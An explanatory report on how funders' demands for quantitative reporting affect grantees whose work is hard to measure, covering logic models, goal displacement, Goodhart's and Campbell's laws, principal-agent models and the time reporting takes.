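# How funders' demands for quantitative reporting affect work that is hard to measure

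## What do funders ask grantees to report, and which work fits the forms badly?

Organisations that receive grants for a public purpose (grantees) report to the funder what they did with the money and what came of it. Funders include foundations, government departments, aid agencies and wealthy individuals, and grantees include charities, universities, research groups and local authorities. A report usually contains accounts, a written narrative and a set of numbers, and most of the argument about reporting concerns the numbers. A vaccination charity can count the children it has vaccinated, but a group that campaigns for a change in the law, or helps a ministry learn to run its own budget, may do good work for years and be able to count little besides the meetings it held.

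### One grant, step by step

Most report forms are based on a chain of steps that evaluators call a logic model or results chain. In *Measuring Social Change* (2019), a book on how charities and social enterprises judge their own performance, Alnoor Ebrahim draws this chain from inputs and activities through outputs to outcomes, for individuals and then for society. For example, a foundation might give $300,000 over two years to an organisation that trains officials in forty small towns to buy goods and building work by open tender, so that firms compete for contracts instead of getting them through friends. For each step in the chain, the foundation and the organisation agree on an indicator, a quantity the grantee reports as a sign of progress, and a milestone, a result promised by a certain date. Further payment may depend on meeting the milestone.

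| Step | In the training grant | Indicator | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Money, two trainers, a written course | Spending against budget; trainers hired | Both trainers at work by month 3 |
| Output | Officials who have taken the course | Number who complete it | 200 officials by month 12 |
| Outcome | Towns that buy differently | Number of the forty towns that publish their tenders | 24 towns by month 24 |
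| Impact | The part of that change that would not have happened without the training | Rise in the trained towns minus the rise in forty similar, untrained towns | A difference of at least five towns by month 30 |

Suppose that ten of the forty towns published their tenders before the training and twenty-four do so two years later. The organisation has met its milestone and can truthfully report an outcome of fourteen more towns. But in the same two years the national government opened a free website for tenders, and the number rose from ten to nineteen in the forty untrained towns. Nine of the fourteen would probably have changed anyway, which leaves an impact of about five. The organisation could not have worked this out from its own records. Somebody had to collect figures from the untrained towns, which had no obligation to the organisation, six months after the grant ran out.

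People in the field use "output", "outcome" and "impact" loosely. Bridgespan (2023), a firm that advises charities, gives "50 trainings delivered" as an example of an output and uses "outcome" only for changes in the people an organisation aims to serve. "Impact" is more ambiguous. Ebrahim notes that in many manuals it means any change in society that appears after many years, whatever caused it. He uses it only for the difference a piece of work makes, whether early or late. By that definition, the five towns are an impact and the fourteen are not.

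Ebrahim also observes that the chain involves one kind of cause and effect up to the outputs and a different kind after them. The organisation controls the earlier steps, such as hiring the trainers, writing the course and filling the room. What happens afterwards is decided by mayors, contractors and courts, whom the organisation can only hope to have influenced.

In an article for Alliance magazine, Ebrahim compared three funders with a reputation for rigour. None of them usually measured impact directly, though they differed in how close they came. Acumen Fund, which invests in businesses that serve poor people in Africa and Asia, counts outputs such as mosquito nets made and distributed, and relies on published research and expert advice for the link between nets and malaria. The Robin Hood Foundation, which fights poverty in New York City, combines the results of separate studies to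 estimate what each grant adds to its clients' lifetime earnings. For example, some research links a 10 percent rise in test scores to a 4 percent rise in high-school graduation, which in turn is associated with $6,500 more income a year. The foundation treats such figures as placeholders until better research is available. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American government agency that makes large grants to poorer countries, gave Ghana $547 million for roads and ferries, forecast the gain to farmers, and expected no benefits for five years. When Ebrahim wrote, it had planned long-term evaluations but had not yet carried any out. Ebrahim argues that front-line organisations, with less money and fewer researchers, are worse placed than these funders to measure impact.

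### How the practice spread

The logical framework, or logframe, is the oldest reporting form still in wide use. Consultants devised it around 1969 for the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), the American government's main aid agency until 2025, because project plans were too vague for anyone to tell afterwards whether a project had worked. It is a grid whose four rows cover inputs, outputs, the project's purpose and its wider goal. For each row, the planner fills in four columns with what should happen, which indicator will show it, where the figures will come from, and which outside conditions must hold. Other aid agencies adopted the logframe, and Ebrahim notes that funders often require it or something similar.

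A logframe often accompanies a theory of change, which sets out the steps from an activity to its goal and the reasons for expecting each step to follow. A document for the executive board of the United Nations' World Food Programme (WFP) calls the logframe a "more mechanical cousin" of the theory of change, less able to depict subtle or complex relationships. This is because a logframe is a grid, with room for one indicator per box and no good place for a loop, a setback or a change of plan.

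In 1993 Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act, which required federal agencies to set measurable goals and report their progress every year. Charities soon faced the same expectation. United Way of America, the national body for local funds that collect workplace donations and divide them among charities, published a manual on outcome measurement in 1996. Many local United Ways then began to ask charities what had changed for their clients as well as how many they had served. In Britain, the coalition government that took office in 2010 increased aid spending while cutting other budgets, and promised taxpayers results they could count. Under this "results agenda", the aid ministry published targets such as the number of children in school, and ministers set up an independent commission to examine what aid achieved.

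Some foundations have since eased their reporting requirements. When the Covid pandemic began in 2020, several hundred American funders pledged to loosen the conditions on existing grants and ask for less paperwork. *Learning and Evaluation* (2025), a chapter in a national survey by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, a membership body for foundations, describes the bi3 Fund in Cincinnati, which has removed performance metrics and now works out with each grantee what they both want to learn.

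The same survey shows that evaluation has become more common. The share of American respondents who said they evaluated their work was 70 percent in 2011, 76 percent in 2014, 77 percent in 2017 and 96 percent in 2025. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *2025 National Study of Philanthropic Practice* (2025) surveyed every foundation in the country that has staff, and 765 funders replied. The 96 percent includes those who evaluate only "occasionally", and funders interested in good practice were perhaps more likely to reply, so the figure shows how widespread evaluation is but very little about how thorough it is. Eighty percent of funders at least sometimes require their grantees to carry out evaluations, and 38 percent of those funders provide no extra money for it. Over the same years, funders also gave grantees more freedom over how to spend their grants. The median share of grant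 budgets for general running costs, which a grantee can spend on any part of its mission, rose from 20 percent in 2017 to 38 percent in 2025.

### Why funders ask

Funders have legitimate reasons to ask for reports. Grant money sometimes goes missing, and theft is harder when grantees have to show accounts and a list of workshops that someone could visit. A foundation with ten applicants for one grant also needs evidence so that it doesn't choose on charm or personal connections. A grantee's managers can use the figures too. Jumpstart, an American group that sends college students to tutor preschool children in poor neighbourhoods, tracks its volunteer numbers and changes in the children's skills to judge its own progress.

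Most funders spend other people's money and have to account for it. In a 2025 survey by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, 98 percent of foundations used evaluation data to report to their own boards. An aid agency answers to a parliament whose voters will never see the clinic or road they paid for, so a number in a report may be the only evidence they get. The law requires much of this accounting. *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (Natsios 2010) describes the auditors, lawyers and procurement officers who apply a 450-page Foreign Assistance Act and 1,977 pages of purchasing rules to American aid. Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID in the early 2000s, thinks this apparatus has grown enough to do harm, but he traces it to good intentions about accountability and openness.

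People who give away their own money feel much less need for performance data. An article from the early 2000s in the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports interviews with 22 individual donors, nearly all of them rich from finance and investing, who together gave about $50 million a year. The interviewers favoured performance measurement and had planned to ask what an ideal tool would look like. They didn't reach that question because only four of the 22 donors strongly wanted better data on how charities perform.

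Several donors explained that they thought nearly all giving does some good, so it hardly mattered which charity did slightly better. Many gave because they knew and trusted a board member. They had little time to read figures and did not want charities to spend money on producing them. Some distrusted the figures. Seth Klarman, an investor, spoke of "specious precision", and Carter Bales, who ran a private equity firm, feared that any system would focus on whatever was easy to measure, such as the share of spending that went on overheads. Jumpstart's co-founder complained that although his organisation doubled in size and measured its results better every year, no donor had ever come back to offer more because of it.

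The sample of twenty-two financiers from Boston and New York is small and unusual, and the article includes a counterexample. One donor talked for an hour and a half about the figures from Big Brothers of Massachusetts Bay, a mentoring charity, which included the number of volunteers recruited through each marketing channel. The interviews are still some evidence, because the interviewers had hoped for the opposite result. They don't show that measurement is useless to everyone, since the same donors expected foundations to check charities for them. Their answers suggest that the demand for numbers comes less from givers in general than from people who must justify spending to somebody above them.

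### What makes work hard to measure

Some work is hard to measure because its results come late. In late 2001 Natsios and his colleagues were planning a chain of basic health clinics across Afghanistan, under heavy pressure for quick results. He asked USAID's career health staff how long the programme would take to produce measurable results, and they said at least six or seven years. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26 percent since the end of Taliban rule, although other things also changed in Afghanistan in those years, so the whole fall cannot be credited to the programme. A funder who wanted results by the end of a two-year grant would have received a count of buildings and nurses. Natsios also points out that nobody can show that an institution built with aid will survive without it until the aid has stopped, when there is no longer a grant to report on.

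A second difficulty is that results have many causes. The political scientist James Q. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, explains why a city's crime figures are a poor measure of its police. The police may deserve neither blame when robberies rise nor credit when they fall, because the state of a city depends only partly on what its police do. Departments therefore fall back on response times, arrests and the share of cases they solve, which describe police activity and may have no connection with how safe anyone is. Wilson proposes measuring something smaller. A department could pick one troubled neighbourhood, pay a resident to count suspected drug dealers and people sleeping rough at set hours, survey the neighbours by telephone, and repeat both after the police had tried something. Fewer other causes affect the results in a few streets, and the people who live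 there can see the difference. He concedes that some crime would move next door, but thinks the evidence suggests that the amount would be well below the total.

Prevention raises a different problem, because success means that something does not happen. Whether anyone can measure it depends largely on how common the event is. Measles is common where nobody vaccinates, so a vaccination campaign produces a visible drop in cases. Large dams, however, rarely fail. Suppose a dam has a 2 percent chance of failing in any year, and a good inspector halves it to 1 percent. The chance that the dam stands for ten years is about 82 percent without the inspector (0.98 to the tenth power) and about 90 percent with him. The dam will probably stand either way, so ten years without a failure hardly distinguish an excellent inspector from an idle one. The difference would show across a thousand such dams,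 with roughly 180 failures in a decade without good inspectors and 96 with them. An organisation that works to prevent a single event, or one that has never happened, has no such numbers.

Reporting forms also fit badly when only an expert, or somebody on the spot, can see the quality of the work. If two mathematicians each publish one paper in a year, a grants officer who counts papers will score them equally, even if one paper is routine and the other starts a new field. Wilson gives the example of a good high school in a poor part of a city, which may send few pupils to Princeton but many into steady jobs at Lockheed or the Bank of America. University admissions are easy to look up, but the jobs may begin a year or two after graduation, and no routine system records them. A head teacher knows how the school is doing by spending the day in its corridors and classrooms, and Wilson calls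 this method "soaking and poking". Expert judgement is not always a dependable substitute for counts, though. In Wilson's view, policing lacks clear standards that knowledgeable peers enforce, so outside professional reviews of a police force are not very reliable.

Aid agencies do all these kinds of work at once. Natsios sorts USAID's activities into delivering goods and services, building local institutions, and holding long conversations with governments about reform. Staff can count food parcels and bed nets, and they control the delivery. Institutions and reforms take years and need the consent of people in power, who may refuse. He concludes that the programmes easiest to measure precisely are the least transformational, and that the most transformational are the hardest to measure. He presents this maxim as a central principle of development theory but doesn't demonstrate that it is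 one. By transformation he means that a country can run its own services after the aid ends. That makes the maxim nearly true by definition, because such a result depends on other people and appears only after the last report. Countable work doesn't necessarily matter less to the people who receive it, since a bed net can protect a child from malaria.

### Sorting the work

Wilson's book *Bureaucracy* (1989) offers a more systematic way to tell which organisations numbers will suit. It sorts public agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. Natsios, drawing on his time as Wilson's student, summarises the four types. In a production agency, managers can observe both. The usual example is the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. A supervisor there can see clerks handle claims and can check that the right payment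 went out. In a procedural agency, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, managers can see the work but not its result. In a craft agency, staff work out of sight but managers can see the result. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, sends people to distant sites, and its managers can judge the finished structure. In a coping agency, managers can observe neither, and Natsios lists police departments, school systems and the State Department as examples.

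In his account, USAID was always a mixture of craft and coping, and the reforms of the 1990s tried to run it as if it were a production agency. Wilson saw a risk that even in true production agencies, managers would attend to what they could count and neglect the rest. This is one form of goal displacement, in which a number replaces the organisational purpose it was meant to serve.

While Wilson's scheme concerns what a superior can see, Ebrahim and V. Kasturi Rangan, both then at Harvard Business School, built one around what an organisation can bring about. *The Hard Work of Measuring Social Impact* (Julia Hanna, 2010) describes an early version, in which they asked how well anyone understands the link between an organisation's actions and its goal, and how narrow or complex its operations are. In *What Impact?* (2014), Ebrahim and Rangan concluded that, contrary to the common view, some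 organisations would do better to measure short-term outputs or results for individuals than lasting change in society. Ebrahim's 2019 book presents the scheme most clearly, as a grid with uncertainty about cause and effect on one axis and control over outcomes on the other.

In Ebrahim's scheme, an organisation with a *niche* strategy knows what its work causes but controls only one step towards the final outcome, and it should answer for doing that step well. An organisation with an *integrated* strategy combines several well-understood services until it controls enough to answer for long-term outcomes. With an *emergent* strategy, causes are obscure and the organisation has little control, so it adapts as openings appear and reports whom it has influenced. With an *ecosystem* strategy, causes are also obscure, but many organisations pool their efforts to gain some control, and they track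 shared indicators for the whole field. The table classifies five real kinds of work under both schemes. Ebrahim assigned all the grid positions except the safety inspectors', and Wilson, as cited by Natsios, assigned the inspectors' type. The other placements are this report's own, based on their definitions.

| Work | Wilson's type | Ebrahim's grid | What the organisation can fairly report |
|---|---|---|---|
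| Ambulance service (Ziqitza, India) | Production | Causes clear, control low: niche | Response time; quality of care on the way |
| Water, forestry and farm support in Indian villages (Aga Khan Rural Support Programme) | Craft | Causes clear, control high: integrated | Farmers' incomes over many years |
| Workplace safety inspection (OSHA) | Procedural | Causes fairly clear, control low: niche | Inspections made, and how well |
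| Advocacy for informal workers worldwide (the network WIEGO) | Coping | Causes obscure, control low: emergent | Influence on official standards and statistics |
| Ending chronic homelessness in Washington, D.C. (Miriam's Kitchen and over 100 other bodies) | Craft for the city as a whole, coping for any one member | Causes obscure, control shared: ecosystem | A joint count of people still homeless |

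The two schemes differ on homelessness. Ebrahim said in an interview, Tufts Now's *Making Social Change Efforts More Effective* (2019), that the number of chronically homeless people in a city is not difficult to measure. But nobody can divide a fall in that number between the housing, the drug counselling, the job training and the lobbying. The outcome is therefore easy to observe, but any single grantee's impact is almost impossible to know, and a funder that asks each grantee for its own share of the credit is asking it to guess.

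Ebrahim considers the objection that if organisations do not measure outcomes, nobody will learn whether they make a difference. He replies that charities differ in what they know and control, and that an ambulance crew cannot be held responsible for a patient's diet. This works for ambulances because other people have already established that fast emergency care saves lives, just as Acumen can count bed nets because medical researchers have studied how nets affect malaria. The reply is less convincing where nobody has tested whether a service leads to the intended outcome. Miriam's Kitchen began as a very good soup kitchen, and its managers could correctly conclude from counts of meals and guests that they were serving many people well, but not whether the city had fewer homeless people as a result. They changed course because they asked whether they could do more.

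Basic research, like advocacy, falls in the category that is hardest to measure under both schemes. A manager can watch a scientist at a desk without learning whether the thinking is any good, and the results may arrive decades later through other people's work. Much institution-building is almost as hard to measure. Ebrahim told Hanna that, for work of this sort, systems for learning and adapting matter more than conclusive proof of impact. He also said in the interview with Tufts Now that when a funder supports a set of organisations working on one problem, the funder, not the grantees, should measure what they achieve together. In the invented training grant, the organisation could report on its courses and, with some effort, on what its forty towns did next. The foundation would arrange and pay for the comparison with the forty other towns.

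## Why can measuring part of a job make the rest of it worse?

Counting the officials who finish a training course does not in itself harm the course. Problems may arise when something the organisation needs, such as the next payment or a renewal, depends on the count, because its managers then have a reason to care about the number for its own sake. Sociologists, economists and a central banker have each described what may follow, and people often call all of their different explanations "Goodhart's law". Some of the explanations involve cheating, while others apply to a grantee that is honest and devoted to its mission, and each would show up differently in the data.

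### Rules that turn into purposes

The American sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy. A large office needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and promotes those who do. After some years they value the rule itself and apply it even where it defeats its purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica, on Byrd's American expedition, had interrupted the five years of continuous residence in the United States that he needed to qualify.

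Nobody gained from that refusal. Merton's officials behave this way because they have learned their job too well, not because they are lazy or corrupt. A foundation's programme officer would do the same if she held the training organisation to its target of training 200 officials by month 12, even after an election had replaced half the officials worth training.

In his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr blamed rewards, rather than habits, when people neglect part of their job. Universities hope that professors will teach well, but promote them for their publications. A professor who neglects his students knows what a university is for, but is responding sensibly to what his university rewards. Kerr thought organisations make this mistake partly because they are drawn to objective measures, and publications are easy to count.

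Kerr wanted organisations to reward the behaviour they hoped for. According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), later accounting research reduced this advice to the design of bonus schemes, as if measuring and paying were enough to get the right behaviour. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (1994) makes a different objection, that people bring their own goodness and judgement to their work, and that no organisation can supply these by design. This matters for charities, where many people accept low pay because they believe in the work. Their belief doesn't remove the problem, though, because even a devoted team needs its grant renewed.

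### Numbers that stop meaning what they meant

Goodhart's law began as a throwaway joke about monetary policy. Central banks had noticed that certain totals, such as the amount of cash and bank deposits in a country, moved in step with the wider economy, and they began to use them to guide policy. The relationships then broke down. In an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and property crash of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the totals that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2006) used the law seriously, to examine inflation in the euro area.

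The comparison with other totals strengthens the remark, since an oil shock alone should have upset targeted and untargeted totals alike. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, cites a similar result from a study of several developed economies. In each country, the targeted total had a different relationship to the economy from the other totals. Some of this may be luck, because a central bank will tend to pick the total with the best forecasting record, and a record that was partly luck will get worse whether or not anyone targets that total.

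Goodhart's law can apply even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose that, before the training grant, the towns that published their tenders were mostly towns that bought honestly, because mayors with something to hide kept their contracts private. Publication was then a good sign of honest buying. Once the trainers need 24 towns to publish, they will press every mayor to do so, including mayors who have already agreed privately on who will win. The count of towns that publish will be accurate, but publication will no longer be a good sign of honest buying.

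In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a related law: the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Both effects can be seen in the share of crimes that the police solve, one of the figures Wilson saw departments fall back on. Officers can raise it by not recording a complaint until they have solved it. In the 1960s the sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The police improved their figures this way, but they went easier on the men who admitted to the most crimes. Skolnick also believed that some of the confessions were false.

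Around 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, hired outside contractors to teach pupils who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by arguing that everyone had agreed to define success as a higher score on it. Test scores can be a fair guide to how much pupils know, but they become a poor one when teachers try to raise the scores instead of teaching the subject.

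Most of the early evidence for Campbell's law consisted of anecdotes like these. One of the better ones comes from Chicago, where people distrusted the election returns, which had elaborate safeguards against fraud, but trusted the census, which had few. Jobs and power depended on the votes, while for decades hardly any political decision had depended on the census.

### Several tasks, only one of them counted

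Economists call the party that delegates work the principal and the party that does it the agent. In the standard model, the agent had a single task, and economists asked how strongly to reward results without making his income too risky. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks to divide his attention among. They began with an American dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

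In the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and thinking skills, which nobody measures. The school pays her a fixed wage plus a rate α for each point of measured performance. If she does some of both kinds of teaching, the best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value of a little more basic-skills teaching, and B₂ is the value of a little more thinking-skills teaching. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes burdensome to her. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of thinking-skills teaching she drops for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching. The numerator is therefore the gain on what the test covers minus the loss on what it leaves out. The denominator reduces the reward when she dislikes risk (r) and the test is noisy (σ²).

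Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of thinking skills. If thinking skills are also worth 1 per unit, the top line is 0.5, and the school should pay some reward for scores. If thinking skills are worth 3 per unit, the top line is −0.5, and any reward for higher scores does more harm than good. A more accurate test would not help, because σ² doesn't appear in the top line. But if the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a reward for the tested skill also encourages the untested one.

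Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and a job done without care is worthless. They assume the builder is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. For a fixed fee, he divides them as the owner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him put all his effort into speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. The result depends heavily on the builder not caring whether he works carefully, and few people who run charities feel that way about their work.

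Some evidence comes from how firms arrange pay. American makers of electronic components employed their own sales staff in some districts and used independent agents in others. The best predictor of in-house staff was that managers found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food companies let franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties, but typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive. These patterns suggest that firms avoid strong rewards where important work goes unmeasured, but they don't show how much harm such rewards do when firms or funders use them. Firms also have a better chance than foundations of noticing a mistake, since lost customers eventually affect profits. A foundation may never find out that its grantee has stopped doing the unmeasured part of the job.

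### A worked example

Suppose a small team trains town officials and mentors them afterwards. The funder counts hours of training, *x*, but not hours of mentoring, *y*. The team has 40 hours a week, and the true benefit of its work is 2√(*xy*), so each activity is worth more when the team does more of the other, and either alone is worth nothing. Trained officials go back to their old ways if they have nobody to call when a contractor threatens to sue, and mentoring is wasted on officials who never learned the procedure.

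A team that cares only about its mission spends 20 hours on each activity, for a benefit of 2√(20 × 20) = 40. A split of 25 and 15 would give 38.7.

Now the funder makes renewal depend on the number of training hours, and the team values each counted hour at 1, on the same scale as the benefit. It maximises 2√(*xy*) + *x*. Moving an hour from mentoring to training adds √(*y*/*x*) to the benefit through the extra training and takes away √(*x*/*y*) through the lost mentoring, while the reward adds 1. The team keeps moving hours until these balance:

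√(*x*/*y*) − √(*y*/*x*) = 1

This holds when *x* is about 2.62 times *y*, so the team spends 28.9 hours on training and 11.1 on mentoring. The benefit is 2√(28.9 × 11.1), or about 35.8. The funder sees a 45 percent rise in the figure it asked for, while the value of the work has fallen by about 11 percent. The team delivered every hour it reported and cares about its mission as much as before, but it now also has to think about its survival.

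The damage depends on how much the team stands to gain from each counted hour.

| Reward per counted hour | Training hours | Mentoring hours | Change in reported number | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | none | 40.0 |
| 0.5 | 24.9 | 15.1 | +24% | 38.8 |
| 1 | 28.9 | 11.1 | +45% | 35.8 |
| 2 | 34.1 | 5.9 | +71% | 28.3 |

With half the reward, the team still delivers more than half the increase in training, but the loss of benefit shrinks from 4.2 to 1.2. Close to the best split, moving an hour from one activity to the other barely reduces the benefit, and each further hour reduces it more than the last. An indicator may therefore be nearly harmless when its consequences are modest but harmful when the whole grant depends on it. In this team's place, Holmstrom and Milgrom's indifferent builder would drop mentoring for even the smallest reward, and the benefit would fall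 to zero.

So far the reward has only changed how the team divides its hours, but it may also persuade people to work longer. At a reward of 1, the team puts 72 percent of its time into training whatever the total, and each hour yields a benefit of about 0.894 instead of 1. It therefore needs 44.7 hours, nearly 12 percent more than before, to get back to a benefit of 40. If the team works longer than that, the reward increases the overall benefit. At 48 hours the benefit is 42.9, even though the team still does too little mentoring. A team that had been working fewer hours gains much more easily. For example, a team working 25 hours, evenly split, has a benefit of 25, and a reward that brought it up to 40 hours would raise this to 35.8.

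The result also depends on each activity making the other more useful. If the benefit were *x* + *y*, an hour of training would replace an hour of mentoring with no loss, and the funder could reward whichever was easier to count. The example also assumes that the team started with the right balance. A team that preferred mentoring might spend 8 hours on training and 32 on mentoring, for a benefit of 32, and would do better if a funder pushed it some way towards training. The formula and the reward are invented, so the 11 percent is not an estimate for any real organisation.

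### Why staff stop finding things out

The team in the worked example already knows what good work looks like, but in many grants someone has to find out first, by visiting towns or getting to know the people in a ministry. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why tight control can discourage this effort to learn. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A funder may have the right to reject any plan, but if it knows far less than the grantee, it will usually accept what the grantee proposes.

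Both parties can spend effort on learning which project would work. The funder succeeds with probability *E* and then imposes the project it likes best. If the funder learns nothing, it accepts the grantee's suggestion, provided the grantee has learned something, which happens with probability *e*. The grantee chooses its effort so that

(1 − *E*) · *b* = *g*′(*e*)

Here *b* is the grantee's gain from carrying out its preferred project, and *g*′(*e*) is the added burden of investigating a little more. As *E* rises, the grantee's knowledge determines the outcome less often, so the grantee investigates less.

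Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best project is worth 100 to the funder and the grantee's favourite is worth 80 on average. Left alone, the grantee finds its favourite 80 percent of the time, which gives the funder 64. Suppose also that this chance falls in proportion to the likelihood that the funder takes over. If the funder learns enough to take over in a quarter of cases, the grantee's chance falls to 60 percent, and the funder gets 25 + 0.75 × 0.6 × 80 = 61. If it can take over in half of cases, it gets 66. A funder that acts on a little knowledge can therefore do worse than one that stays out, although a funder with real expertise does better by using it. These figures leave out what the funder spends on learning about the projects.

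In the model, grantees also have a reason to withhold information. Information that helps the funder investigate makes it more likely to overrule them, so a grantee whose goals differ from the funder's may prefer that the funder know less. The funder also can't easily commit to not interfering. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) observe in *Informal Authority In Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top regardless of any promise.

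*When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2019) applies the argument to foreign aid. Much of what aid staff learn is soft information, which a skilled person on the spot can act on but nobody else can verify. Honig imagines a job-training project for young people, run with a country's youth ministry. A year in, a well-connected aid worker senses that the minister is about to lose his post and that his successor will want nothing to do with his projects. She could start consulting the minister less and add more career civil servants to the steering committee, but she couldn't prove to headquarters that this was wise. If her instructions don't allow such changes, she has little reason to cultivate the contacts who would have warned her.

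In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss overrules a proposal after seeing it, whereas a funder that sets indicators decides much of the answer in advance. Honig treats indicators as a form of control even when nobody intends them as one, and cites a review that found about 200 standard indicators at USAID, down from 500. Extending the model to indicators is reasonable, since in both cases the person doing the work learns things that will not affect the decision. But parts of the original paper count against using it to oppose reporting in general. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with the monitoring of known wrongs, such as embezzlement, where more checking makes people behave better. A funder can therefore audit the accounts without losing any of the initiative they describe.

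They also find that measuring performance better can increase an agent's freedom. A manager who shares in the profits has less reason to choose badly, so the boss has less reason to interfere. In the 1980s, General Electric's head office ran its mature businesses through strict budgets and bonuses and otherwise paid them little attention. It was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where good financial incentives were harder to design. A grantee whose work can be counted might likewise gain independence by reporting good numbers. Funders are more tempted to supervise work that lacks good measures, which is often the work where local knowledge matters most.

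Honig acknowledges that looser control can have drawbacks. Local elites may win over field staff, or the staff may make honest mistakes or act on their prejudices. Some work also goes best when everyone follows the same procedure, and Honig compares such work to baking a cake.

### Numbers that protect the organisation

Honig explains that an aid agency may keep using an indicator that damages the work because the agency itself answers to a parliament or board that can cut its budget or close it. Some agencies have much more to fear than others. An agency that must show measurable success to suspicious legislators has to manage its field staff to produce figures. The indicator then makes the agency look legitimate, even if it doesn't show how the work is going.

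This fits Merton's distinction between a practice's declared purpose and the other functions it performs. The historian Jerry Muller, in *A Mertonian Toolkit*, explains that institutions may survive because of these other functions, which can be beneficial, harmful or both. An agency that collects figures to protect itself may be acting reasonably. If the figures save a good health programme from a hostile budget committee, the hours its nurses spent on forms may have been worth it. But work that produces no figures suffers, because it becomes a liability to the agency however useful it is.

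### What data could show

| Mechanism | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement (Merton) | Staff keep to an indicator after events have made it pointless, even when no reward depends on it | Staff drop it as soon as the reward ends |
| Misplaced reward (Kerr; Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Counted work really rises and uncounted work falls, most of all where both need the same hours | Uncounted work holds steady or rises too |
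| Goodhart's law | A targeted indicator loses its link with an independent measure of results, while untargeted ones keep theirs | All indicators lose it equally, or none does |
| Campbell's law | Reported figures pull away from an outside recount as the stakes rise | Recounts agree with the reports at high stakes |
| Control against initiative (Aghion and Tirole; Honig) | Tightly controlled staff learn less about local conditions, and results suffer most where conditions change fast | Control does equal harm in stable and unstable places, or none |
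| Measuring for legitimacy (Honig) | Agencies that fear for their budgets count more, even where the work suits counting badly | The amount of counting follows the type of work, whatever the agency has to fear |

Kerr's claim and the multitask model are hard to test, because showing that uncounted work has declined requires measuring it. Researchers can do so if nothing depends on their figures, for instance by interviewing the mentored officials and keeping the answers from the funder. They can test the control argument by counting how often superiors overrule their staff, but Aghion and Tirole warn that this number needs correcting, because people stop proposing what they expect to be refused. The legitimacy argument is hard to test because cause and effect may be reversed. Parliaments may watch an agency closely because its projects have been failing, and researchers who made a simple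 comparison would then blame the reporting for failures that came first.

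## What do recipients object to, and how do funders answer?

Many recipients dislike reporting, though the theories about distorted effort don't depend on this. Some of their objections concern matters that the theories leave out, such as the hours reporting takes and whether anyone reads the result. Answering one objection may not resolve the others. A foundation that cuts its form from ten pages to two saves its grantees some time but may still ask about the wrong things.

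### The hours

The best figures on time come from the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), an American organisation that surveys grantees about their funders. CEP's *Grantees Report Back* (Buteau and Chu, January 2011) analysed answers from more than 24,000 grantees of 130 foundations and found that the typical grantee spent 20 hours on monitoring, reporting and evaluation. *Reimagining Reporting, Part 1* (Mei and Groleger, 2025) summarises a later CEP study of 61 funders, in which the time grantees spent on a single funder's requirements fell from eight hours before the Covid pandemic to six after it. The two studies' samples differ, so their figures don't show that the time fell from 20 hours to six.

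If an hour of staff time costs $50, 20 hours of reporting cost $1,000, which is 1 percent of a $100,000 grant but 20 percent of a $5,000 grant. One respondent to a 2025 survey by the Charity Insights Canada Project at Carleton University had stopped applying for grants under $10,000 because the reporting often outweighed the benefit. *The Burden of Reporting*, based on the survey's roughly 730 responses, found that only 8 percent of Canadian charities could easily manage their reporting, while 65 percent called the burden moderate to overwhelming. The 65 percent combines charities that found the burden moderate with those that found it overwhelming, and the two groups may differ greatly in size.

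The hours may look small only because CEP asks about one funder at a time. In *Practices That Matter*, a report for an American campaign to simplify grant paperwork, Bearman (2013) argues that the harm comes from many funders' separate requirements combined. The Canadian results support this only in part. Charities with more than 20 funders tended to report lighter burdens than those with six to 20. The Canadian researchers think a key reason is that the charities with more funders were asked for fewer kinds of report. The variety of reports may therefore matter more than the number of funders. Several respondents complained of having to describe one programme to several funders in different formats.

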